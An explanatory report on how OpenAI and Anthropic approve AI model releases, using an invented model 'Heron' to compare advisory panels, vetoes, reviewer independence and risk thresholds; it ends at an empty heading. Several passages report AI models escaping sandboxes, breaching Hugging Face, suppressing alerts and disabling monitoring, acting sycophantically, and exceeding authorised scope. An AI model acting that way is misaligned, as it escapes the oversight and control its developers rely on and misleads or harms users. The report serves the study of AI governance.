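# How AI developers approve model releases: internal sign-off, review panels and the evidence on expert judgement

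## What does it mean to sign off an AI model for release?

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to large AI models, which are programs that acquire their abilities through training on vast quantities of text and other data. Engineers can't tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, so the developer has to test the trained model and judge from the results whether the risk of serious harm is acceptable. For instance, a criminal might use the model to break into a hospital's computers, or the model might take actions its operators never authorised. Sign-off is the recorded approval a model must have before it moves to its next stage of training, internal use or release. The go/no-go decision is the final choice to proceed with a deployment or hold it back.

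An approver judges that a model's risks are acceptable, not that the model is harmless. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce the risks to exactly zero. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable for the particular model under review.

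### Three points of approval

In this invented example, a company called Larkfield is developing a model called Heron. Its engineers expect Heron to find software flaws better than anything they have built before, which would make it useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it. Larkfield roughly follows the scheme in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), in which a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment.

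The question of approval arises well before anyone outside the company sees the model, because abilities grow during training and a half-trained Heron may already be a hazard to Larkfield's own network. At intervals the engineers run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. They give Heron fifty programs with known flaws and count how many it exploits. They also write a safeguards assessment of how well the barriers around the model hold, including whether the sandbox, a sealed computing environment, keeps Heron off the internet and how quickly staff can stop it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold may not be released until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

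In September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from trial and reward. A recent incident had given it reason to argue this. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic delayed a model before training began. It moved the start of pre-training, the long first phase, from November to January to improve its security and its work on alignment, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei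 said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Next, Larkfield's staff want to use Heron for their own programming. This is internal deployment. No customer uses the model, but it leaves the sandbox. At OpenAI, employees can give such a model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, as IT之家 notes, so the safeguards assessment from training no longer describes the conditions it works in. A model in internal use can also help to build its successor. Anthropic has begun an experimental 14-day wait after training each new model before staff may use it for research on the next one's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Formal processes cover internal deployment less consistently than public release. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models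 that the company has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to those deployed internally.

External release, the last of the three, can be narrow or broad. Larkfield could offer Heron to a few chosen firms, sell access to everyone through its own servers, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It could later withdraw a service that runs on its servers, but not weights that thousands of people have copied. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes its abilities, the tests it went through and the safeguards around it.

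A risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish one every three to six months, covering its models together, and to explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. The central quantity is residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. If Heron can exploit forty of the fifty flaws and Larkfield's filter refuses 97 per cent of requests for help with an attack, the residual risk comes from what people could do with the 3 per cent it lets through and what they could do once they learned to get round the filter altogether.

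*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces its use to safety-critical industries. A system card, by contrast, may report test results without arguing for a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured somewhat like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, among them that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the company has considered the right threats. A critic can then challenge one claim and see how much of the argument depends on it. Full safety cases are still rare, and OpenAI calls them an aspiration, since each new level of capability brings complications that make the rigour of aviation or nuclear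 power hard to match.

Developers have withheld models at this final stage. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared several developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically call for evaluations not only during training and before deployment but also after deployment.

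### Who writes, who challenges, who decides, who oversees

At Larkfield, the engineers who ran the tests write Heron's assessment. Colleagues from other teams challenge it, looking for tests that were too easy or threats that nobody listed. The chief executive makes the decision, and a board committee that takes no part in the daily work oversees how she makes it. Anthropic's procedure for its Risk Reports divides the work similarly. Internal experts draft the report, and other staff comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, then receive that decision along with the report and the internal criticism.

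Keeping writers and challengers apart helps because a writer's mistaken assumption can hide the evidence against it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the chief scientist's explanation that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring might have shown that the estimate was too low. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI later ran its upgraded monitoring on a simulation of the incident and concluded that an alert could have come more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. That is the company's own reconstruction, made with hindsight. Still,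 it would have taken very little effort to give a challenger the standing to ask what would happen if the estimate were wrong.

Timing also limits oversight. A board that learns of a decision afterwards can change the rules or replace the person who made it, but if Larkfield has already published Heron's weights, the board cannot undo the release.

### Recommending, deciding and blocking

Many developers put a panel somewhere in this chain, and its influence depends on what power it holds. Suppose Heron has reached the last gate. Besides the results above, the file shows that two hired testers got round the filter after three days' work. The chief executive proposes general release on Monday. Of the five reviewers who read the file, three would let only vetted security firms use Heron until the engineers have repaired the filter, and two would accept Monday's launch. They decide by simple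 majority, though another voting rule might produce a different result.

If the panel is advisory, it can only recommend the restricted release. The chief executive can read the recommendation, decide that skilled attackers have other tools anyway, and release the model to everyone without breaking any rule. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group similarly makes expert recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject.

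If the panel decides, the security firms get Heron on Monday and nobody else does.

If the panel has a veto, it blocks the general release the chief executive proposed but cannot order the restricted one instead. The chief executive thinks a launch to a few dozen firms is not worth the staff it would take, so she waits for the repair, and no one gets Heron for six weeks. The evidence and the reviewers' opinions were the same throughout.

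A veto lets a panel block a release but not order one. If the chief executive had wanted to hold Heron back, only a panel with the power to decide could have released it over her objection. A recommendation carries more weight than its formal status suggests if the board will also read it, because she then has to explain why she set it aside.

### Four tests of independence

All of this assumes that reviewers say what they think. Independence here means that reviewers are free from influence by the people whose work they judge, and one can assess it by asking four questions whose answers can be checked.

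Reviewers' independence depends partly on who appoints and removes them. If Larkfield's chief executive can replace a reviewer before the next model, that reviewer has an incentive to approve the current one. Anthropic chooses the reviewers for formal external reviews of its Risk Reports, but it must consult its board and get the Trust's approval.

A safety lead who signs off a release and answers to the head of product is in a different position from one who answers to the board. For outside reviewers, the equivalent question is who controls their findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers of a review published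 under such terms cannot know whether other reviews were vetoed.

The people who judge a release may also gain or lose from it. Employees may hold shares whose value rises with a successful launch, and an outside firm may hope for the next contract. Anthropic bars formal external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Its example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team that depends entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Incentives can also affect a whole organisation. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the allegation.

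Outside reviewers' access to information varies. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the Risk Report alone and call their review relatively lightweight, though they expect different terms in future. ITPro reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside organisations, which can, depending on the evaluation, receive partly trained versions of a model, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the researchers responsible.

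A reviewer is often independent on some of these counts but not others. Larkfield's own engineers can see everything about Heron but depend on Larkfield for their salaries. A professor with no tie to the company may be free to write what she likes, but only about a document that Larkfield chose to show her. Calling a reviewer "independent" therefore tells readers very little unless it is clear which of the four counts is meant.

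### Two ways to be wrong

Larkfield can release a Heron that turns out to be dangerous, or hold back one that would have done no harm. The first error largely harms people who had no say in the decision, and some of that harm is irreversible. The harm from the second is easier to overlook. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits, and recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came just a few years later. Delay also has a commercial cost. Mathur reports that only a few months often separate the leading American developers, so a six-week delay is substantial. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage while it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

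Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development, and the world could be less safe than if nobody had stopped. The reasoning is sound but limited. Any company can invoke it at any time, and Anthropic itself writes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. The argument increases the estimated downside of waiting without reducing the harm that a dangerous model would cause.

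Let *p* be the probability that Heron would cause a serious harm, *L* the loss from that harm, and *D* the loss from withholding a safe model. Releasing Heron has an expected loss of *pL*, and withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*. Release has the lower expected loss only when *p* is smaller than *D*/(*D* + *L*). If Larkfield judges the harm to be 99 times as bad as the delay, it should release Heron only when the probability of harm is below 1 per cent. Two reviewers may therefore agree entirely about the tests but disagree about release because one gives more weight to the harm of delay.

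A company is also more likely to discover that it released a harmful model than that it withheld a safe one. The harm from a release tends to become apparent eventually, but withholding a model means there is no evidence of how safe it would have been in use. A company reviewing its past decisions will therefore find it hard to tell whether it has been too cautious.

Six weeks later, the repaired Heron comes back for general release. This time all five reviewers accept the 1 per cent line, and each writes down a probability of serious harm: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 3 and 6 per cent. Three of the five estimates are under the line, so a majority vote would release Heron. The average is just over 2 per cent, so averaging the estimates would hold it back, as would letting any one member veto the release. If the chief executive follows the reviewer she trusts most, the outcome depends on which reviewer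 that is. All five are competent and have read the same file. When informed people disagree like this, whose view prevails, and how?

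## Who decides on a release at OpenAI?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a person he designates makes every go/no-go decision. The framework calls this role "OpenAI Leadership". The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of leaders from different parts of the company, first reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The board of directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI set out these rules in the framework's second version, in April 2025, and Appendix B lists who does what.

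### What the panel reviews

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), any of which could lead to harm on that scale. Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the search for exploitable flaws. It is Critical if, without a person's help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Heron, the invented model that exploited forty of fifty known flaws, might well count as High. Its score is weak evidence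 about whether it is Critical, because all fifty flaws were already known.

Only launches covered by the framework go to the SAG. The framework covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, and agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only staff will use them. It also covers changes to an existing model that make the earlier reports on it out of date, but not updates with no plausible chance of reaching a new threshold. In doubtful cases, the SAG itself decides whether the framework applies, and so whether it reviews the model. The SAG also approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm.

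### Two reports and three findings

The SAG works from two documents. One of them, the Capabilities Report, covers what the model can do. Staff run automated tests, each with an indicative threshold, which is a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. They test a version that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker would try to get past the refusals, and they give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance.

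Suppose Heron belonged to OpenAI and the indicative threshold was 35 of the 50 flaws. Heron exploited 40, so it would be over the threshold. The SAG could then find that Heron had reached High, or ask for a "deep dive", a slower study that might bring in expert attackers or outside evaluators. If Heron had exploited only 30, the SAG could have concluded that it was below the threshold and recommended nothing further. The SAG would use the scores in making its finding but wouldn't be bound by them, and it may also consider other factors, such as how robust the tests were.

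The Safeguards Report lists the ways the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well those work, assesses the residual risk and notes the limits of the information available. For misuse, it can argue that attackers cannot get the model to help, that monitors will catch attackers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Heron's filter supports the first argument, but the two testers got round it, which seriously weakens that argument. If only vetted security firms could use Heron, the report could rely on the third argument instead, and the weak filter would matter less.

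After reading both reports, the SAG can make one of three findings. It can be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and recommend deployment. It can ask for more tests of the safeguards. Or it can find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones, or a different kind of deployment. None of these options is a recommendation against any release, and the SAG is supposed to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. This approach is practical, since an executive is more likely to accept a specific fix than a refusal. But it means the panel assumes from the start that the model will be released in some form, and looks for the right conditions.

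OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently minimize". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the second version, calls it clearly better than the first but objects that the sections on safeguards leave out the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is strong because, without a numerical limit, a reviewer who puts the risk at 3 per cent and one who puts it at 0.5 per cent may both call it sufficiently minimised, and readers of their recommendation would not learn that they disagreed. Larkfield's five reviewers had all accepted a limit of 1 per cent, so anyone could see whose estimates exceeded it.

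The SAG also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges a deployment. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. The announcement is therefore the most useful of them, because it at least lets outsiders see that OpenAI has lowered its requirements and dispute the reasons.

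### Who can overrule the panel

If the SAG's members disagree, its chair makes any final decision the group needs to make. If Larkfield's five reviewers had worked under OpenAI's rules, their recommendation would have depended on which of them was chair. The framework has no voting rule and does not require the chair to report a minority's reasons.

The SAG's recommendation is strictly advisory. Leadership accepts any residual risk and can also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI explains this rule by saying that the SAG has no ability to "filibuster". The concern is reasonable, because a panel that could stall a launch by never finishing its review would in effect have a veto. But the rule goes further than this concern requires, because it lets leadership proceed without the SAG even when the SAG hasn't missed a deadline.

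OpenAI must document the reports that reach the SAG, along with the SAG's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. If an executive overruled the panel, colleagues could therefore find out and report a suspected breach of the framework through the company's procedure for raising concerns. This probably restrains executives more than the formal rules suggest, at least in a company whose researchers can easily find work elsewhere.

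The board oversees releases through its Safety and Security Committee, which has "visibility" into the process and can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. Where necessary, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Appendix B does not require the committee to approve a launch beforehand, so OpenAI can release a model without any director voting on it.

OpenAI described a stronger power in September 2024, when it announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It named as members Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who would be chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief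 executive, had belonged to the committee when the company set it up that May but was not among the members named in September. A power to delay is more useful than a power to reverse because the committee can use it before any harm occurs, but only if it hears about the problem in time. Outsiders can't tell how often the committee has used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release.

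### How independent are the reviewers?

Leadership appoints the members of the SAG and its chair. Members serve for one year, after which leadership may reappoint them, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. OpenAI says this is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. But it weakens members' independence, because a member who objects to a launch may need the same executive's goodwill to be reappointed. Appendix B has no rule on removing members during their term, so it doesn't protect them from that either.

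The members are company leaders whose regular jobs are in the organisation Altman runs. They make recommendations to leadership but have no separate right under the framework to take a disagreement to the board, so a director would have to ask to learn of one.

OpenAI also brought its safety staff closer to its researchers in July 2026, when it placed its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. Safety engineers who work alongside the people training a model learn early what it can do and can still change its design, while a separate department may see only a finished product and a launch date. But integration also makes one executive responsible for both the progress of the research and the objections that would slow it, and that executive can settle the conflict before anyone outside the department hears of it. Both arguments have merit, and a company could satisfy both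 by letting safety engineers work inside research teams while the people who review their evidence report to someone else. The SAG doesn't provide that separation because, under the framework, it oversees the rules in partnership with the head of the safety organisation and reports to the chief executive.

The framework does not bar SAG members from holding shares in OpenAI or require them to declare their holdings. The Anthropic rules on outside reviewers described above are stricter, though employees who review their own company's work could hardly meet them.

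The SAG has good access to information. It receives both reports and all other relevant material, and it can order further tests. It may also consult independent experts, who need not specialise in AI. A biologist, for example, may be more useful for assessing biological risks. Since OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have also begun assessing its models and safeguards on site.

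Members of the Safety and Security Committee do not work for the chief executive, but they depend on others to tell them what they need to know. The other body is better informed but less independent, and the framework doesn't require it to alert the committee.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The document describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach and refers readers to Appendix B for details of how the company governs deployment (OpenAI, 2026). The decision-makers therefore stayed the same, but the range of risks widened. OpenAI now counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. An attack through Heron that shut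 down hospitals and killed two hundred people would meet this threshold but fall well short of the older definition of severe harm.

The new document also requires OpenAI to write down, before accepting a model's risks, why they are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. For Heron, the justification might hold only while nobody had published a quick way round the filter. A reviewer could later check whether that was still true without reassessing the whole justification. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate", wording that again could allow OpenAI to proceed without them.

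A second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk for European purposes. OpenAI Ireland is the legal provider of the company's most capable models in the EU. The framework gives its directors no stated power to stop a launch. Material changes to the framework go to these directors and to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within thirty days. As with a release, the SAG recommends changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and leadership decides, so leadership can change the rules it applies, subject to the board.

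The post of 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*, extends review to more of a model's life. The *Preparedness Framework* mainly covers deployment, though OpenAI also applies it at a chosen checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk. The newer scheme, which Larkfield roughly follows, calls for alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model. This is an improvement for internal deployment, which the earlier rules covered unevenly. The post is less clear about who conducts the reviews. It says the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee, whereas the 2025 framework has the SAG review every deployment within scope.

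A new *Preparedness Framework* could settle the point. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026 because the existing text, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

### Three release decisions

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a post-mortem that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that its automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The launch process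 included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong.

The objectors were therefore testers, and OpenAI overrode them on the basis of numbers that measured something else. In its account, the company names neither the testers nor the person who made the decision. The *Preparedness Framework* would probably not have helped, since a change in a model's manner does not make it more able to help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI had also just removed persuasion from the framework in its second version, on the ground that the risks did not meet the definition of severe harm. It promised afterwards to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. That promise gives testers' doubts more weight, but someone must still decide how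 much doubt is enough to block a launch.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity under the framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. By mid-August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run remained on hold. Some work on Astra continued in environments that met stricter security standards, while a significant number of other tasks waited for their environments to meet them.

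On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first Critical designation. AFP reported that the rollout began two days later with selected customers, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company made separate decisions about the model and about its most dangerous use, much as Larkfield's reviewers wanted to do with Heron. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, first to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. The argument that releasing such a capable model is safe depends almost entirely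 on how well the company vets its customers.

OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It did not halt all work on Astra in August, though it had then established only that the model might be Critical. It later designated the model Critical and released it while the updated framework was apparently still unpublished. This sequence can be defended, because the company had introduced stricter controls and held back the work that did not meet them. But OpenAI was writing the standard in the same weeks it needed to meet it, which makes the standard a weaker check than one agreed beforehand.

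Under the framework, the SAG should have assessed Astra's abilities and safeguards, and Altman or his designee should have decided on the release. OpenAI announced the designation with the words "we now believe". The framework commits the company to publishing its reasons for a major deployment, with any redactions it thinks necessary. It doesn't commit the company to publishing the SAG's recommendation or naming those who disagreed with it, so an outsider can't tell whether the decision to release Astra was unanimous or close.

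In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that the company's process can stop a release at some commercial cost, but poor evidence about who has the power to stop one. If the SAG raised the concern and leadership agreed, the panel worked as intended. If leadership acted on its own, the decision does not show how it would treat a panel that disagreed with it. The framework's commitment to publish reasons applies to models that OpenAI deploys, so a model that stays inside the company can leave even less of a public record than one that is released.

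Leadership is not known to have overruled the SAG in any of the three cases. Such a case would be the most informative, but it is also the kind a company has the least reason to publicise.

### When the failure comes before release

OpenAI's most serious known failure of 2026 happened during testing, when no release was under consideration. In July, agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it experiments with and trains its models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. This last allegation draws on OpenAI's own account.

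The episode exposes a weakness in how the 2025 framework brings cases to the SAG. OpenAI applies the framework during development when its forecasts suggest a severe risk, so if a forecast is too low, the model may not reach the SAG, whose members might have challenged the forecast. The underestimate that OpenAI's chief scientist admitted was this kind of error. The stage-by-stage reviews announced in November should help, because they don't depend on a forecast of severe risk.

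OpenAI has also changed how it handles uncertain security alerts. Under the monitoring rules that Help Net Security describes, likely violations of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within thirty minutes that the alert is false. In a release decision, by contrast, leadership may go ahead while the SAG is still uncertain. The rule gives fairly junior staff a power to block that the SAG lacks, though only over a running experiment and only if the alert reaches them. In October OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

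In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the Safety and Security Committee, and the business that the Foundation oversees. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July.

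## Who decides on a release at Anthropic?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy based on it. Version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives them this authority. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) usually hear of the decision afterwards. Anthropic asks its staff to criticise the evidence and passes their comments to the two people who decide, but the policy sets up no standing panel like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

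### From draft to approval

The two approve the Risk Report, which Anthropic's own experts write. The report must cover at least four threats: models that help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, models that help well-funded teams to make new ones, sabotage by misaligned models, and the automation of research, especially AI research. Cyberattack is not one of the four, so if Larkfield followed this policy, its report would have to cover Heron once the model was on sale but would not have to assess the ability that worried the reviewers most. Its experts would only have to state how they chose the threats.

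The policy doesn't specify how many colleagues must comment on the draft or which teams they should come from, and it doesn't require the authors to answer them. Since April 2026 it has explicitly allowed the authors to use the comments to improve the report. That is sensible, but a corrected report no longer shows what was wrong with the draft. The directors and trustees also receive the comments, so they can still see where colleagues objected.

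Anthropic tried out this kind of criticism in 2025, in a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. The pilot was reviewed by METR and by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, employees who look for flaws in the company's safety arguments. According to Anthropic's alignment blog, both endorsed the stated level of risk but doubted some of the arguments for it. An executive who read only the reviewers' conclusions would have missed these doubts, which is a good reason to send executives the full comments.

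### Risks that other developers already pose

The chief executive and the RSO may not accept on their own what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, which argues that a model adds little to the risk from models already available. Suppose a rival already sells a model that exploits 38 of the fifty flaws on which Larkfield tested Heron. Larkfield could concede that such models are dangerous and still argue that criminals would gain little from the two more that Heron exploits. The argument may be correct in a given case, but every developer can use it in turn. If five companies each raise a risk by a tenth, it ends up about 60 per cent higher, even though each company approved only a small increase.

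When marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can block it. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies even partly on a marginal-risk argument, the report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI's leadership can lower its own requirements in a similar situation if it announces the change. Anthropic's rule is stronger because the people under the most direct competitive pressure cannot make the decision alone.

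But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is "major". The RSO makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the decision probably falls to the RSO, one of the two people whose power the rule limits. A report could also rest mainly on a claim that the risk is low in absolute terms, and mention competitors only in support. The directors and trustees could then dispute the classification only after the report had been approved and sent to them.

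### Approving a single model

Anthropic doesn't issue a new Risk Report for each model, so most releases fall between two reports. When the two executives approve a report, they also decide on the development and deployment plans that follow from it. For a model that comes after the report, the policy mentions only the RSO's general duty to approve relevant decisions based on the company's risk assessments, and describes no separate meeting, file or deadline.

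If Larkfield worked under these rules and finished Heron a week after its latest report, its engineers would test Heron, compare the results with the report's analysis and ask the RSO to approve the release. If Heron was significantly more capable than every model whose risks Larkfield had publicly analysed, the company would also have to publish an analysis of Heron's risks when it released the model, even though the next full report might be almost six months away.

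Anthropic published an analysis of this kind on 7 April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The analysis covers only alignment risk (Anthropic, 2026). Three days later, the company amended it to clarify that some passages concerned failures like those already found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. In September, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 drew on the latest Risk Report in the same way. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and referred readers to the August report for the reasons. A model released between reports therefore relies on the previous report for much of its safety argument. This saves work when the new model resembles earlier ones, but it depends on someone noticing when a model differs from them.

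The policy doesn't require anyone to consult the board or the LTBT about individual releases. The LTBT receives regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, so it may well hear of an important model before its release. Anthropic made these briefings a requirement in April 2026, but the policy doesn't specify how often they must take place.

Anthropic's rules place more emphasis on internal deployment than OpenAI's older framework did. Anthropic must include an internal model in a Risk Report if it finds that the model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those of the models in earlier reports. Any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this threshold. If Anthropic makes such a finding between reports, it has thirty days to publish an analysis. Under these rules, the August 2026 report disclosed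 Model 2, an internal model that the company has no plans to release, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. Another company might not have disclosed a comparable model.

These are duties to publish, however, and staff may already be using the model by then. As part of Anthropic's case on misalignment, the August report also describes a review before internal deployment. The policy does not require this review or give it the power to stop a model. It does commit Anthropic to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report, or to record and report noteworthy departures. If the review counts as such a safeguard, Anthropic can change it without amending the policy but should have to tell readers that it did. In the next report, Anthropic must also look back at each internal deployment that no earlier report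 covered and say whether the decision still seems reasonable. This gives Anthropic a regular opportunity to find mistakes, although it is assessing its own decisions.

### If the two approvers disagree

Suppose Larkfield's chief executive estimates the risk of serious harm from Heron at 0.5 per cent, its Responsible Scaling Officer estimates it at 3 per cent, and both accept a limit of 1 per cent. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no rule for this case. It names no tie-breaker and doesn't refer the question to the board.

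The most natural reading is that the chief executive and the RSO must both approve a release, so either can block it. The RSO would then have more formal power than OpenAI's whole Safety Advisory Group, which leadership can overrule. The policy supports this reading because it lists approving deployment decisions among the RSO's duties, which would hardly be necessary if the chief executive's approval were enough. But the RSO works for a company that the chief executive runs. A chief executive who wanted to proceed could press for a different interpretation of the risk, or look for a different RSO. Anthropic could easily add a sentence to the policy sending every such disagreement to the board, which would protect the RSO as the weaker party.

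The gap matters less if the two rarely disagree, but nobody outside the company can tell how often they do, because Anthropic publishes their joint conclusion and doesn't commit to publishing their separate views.

### How independent is the RSO?

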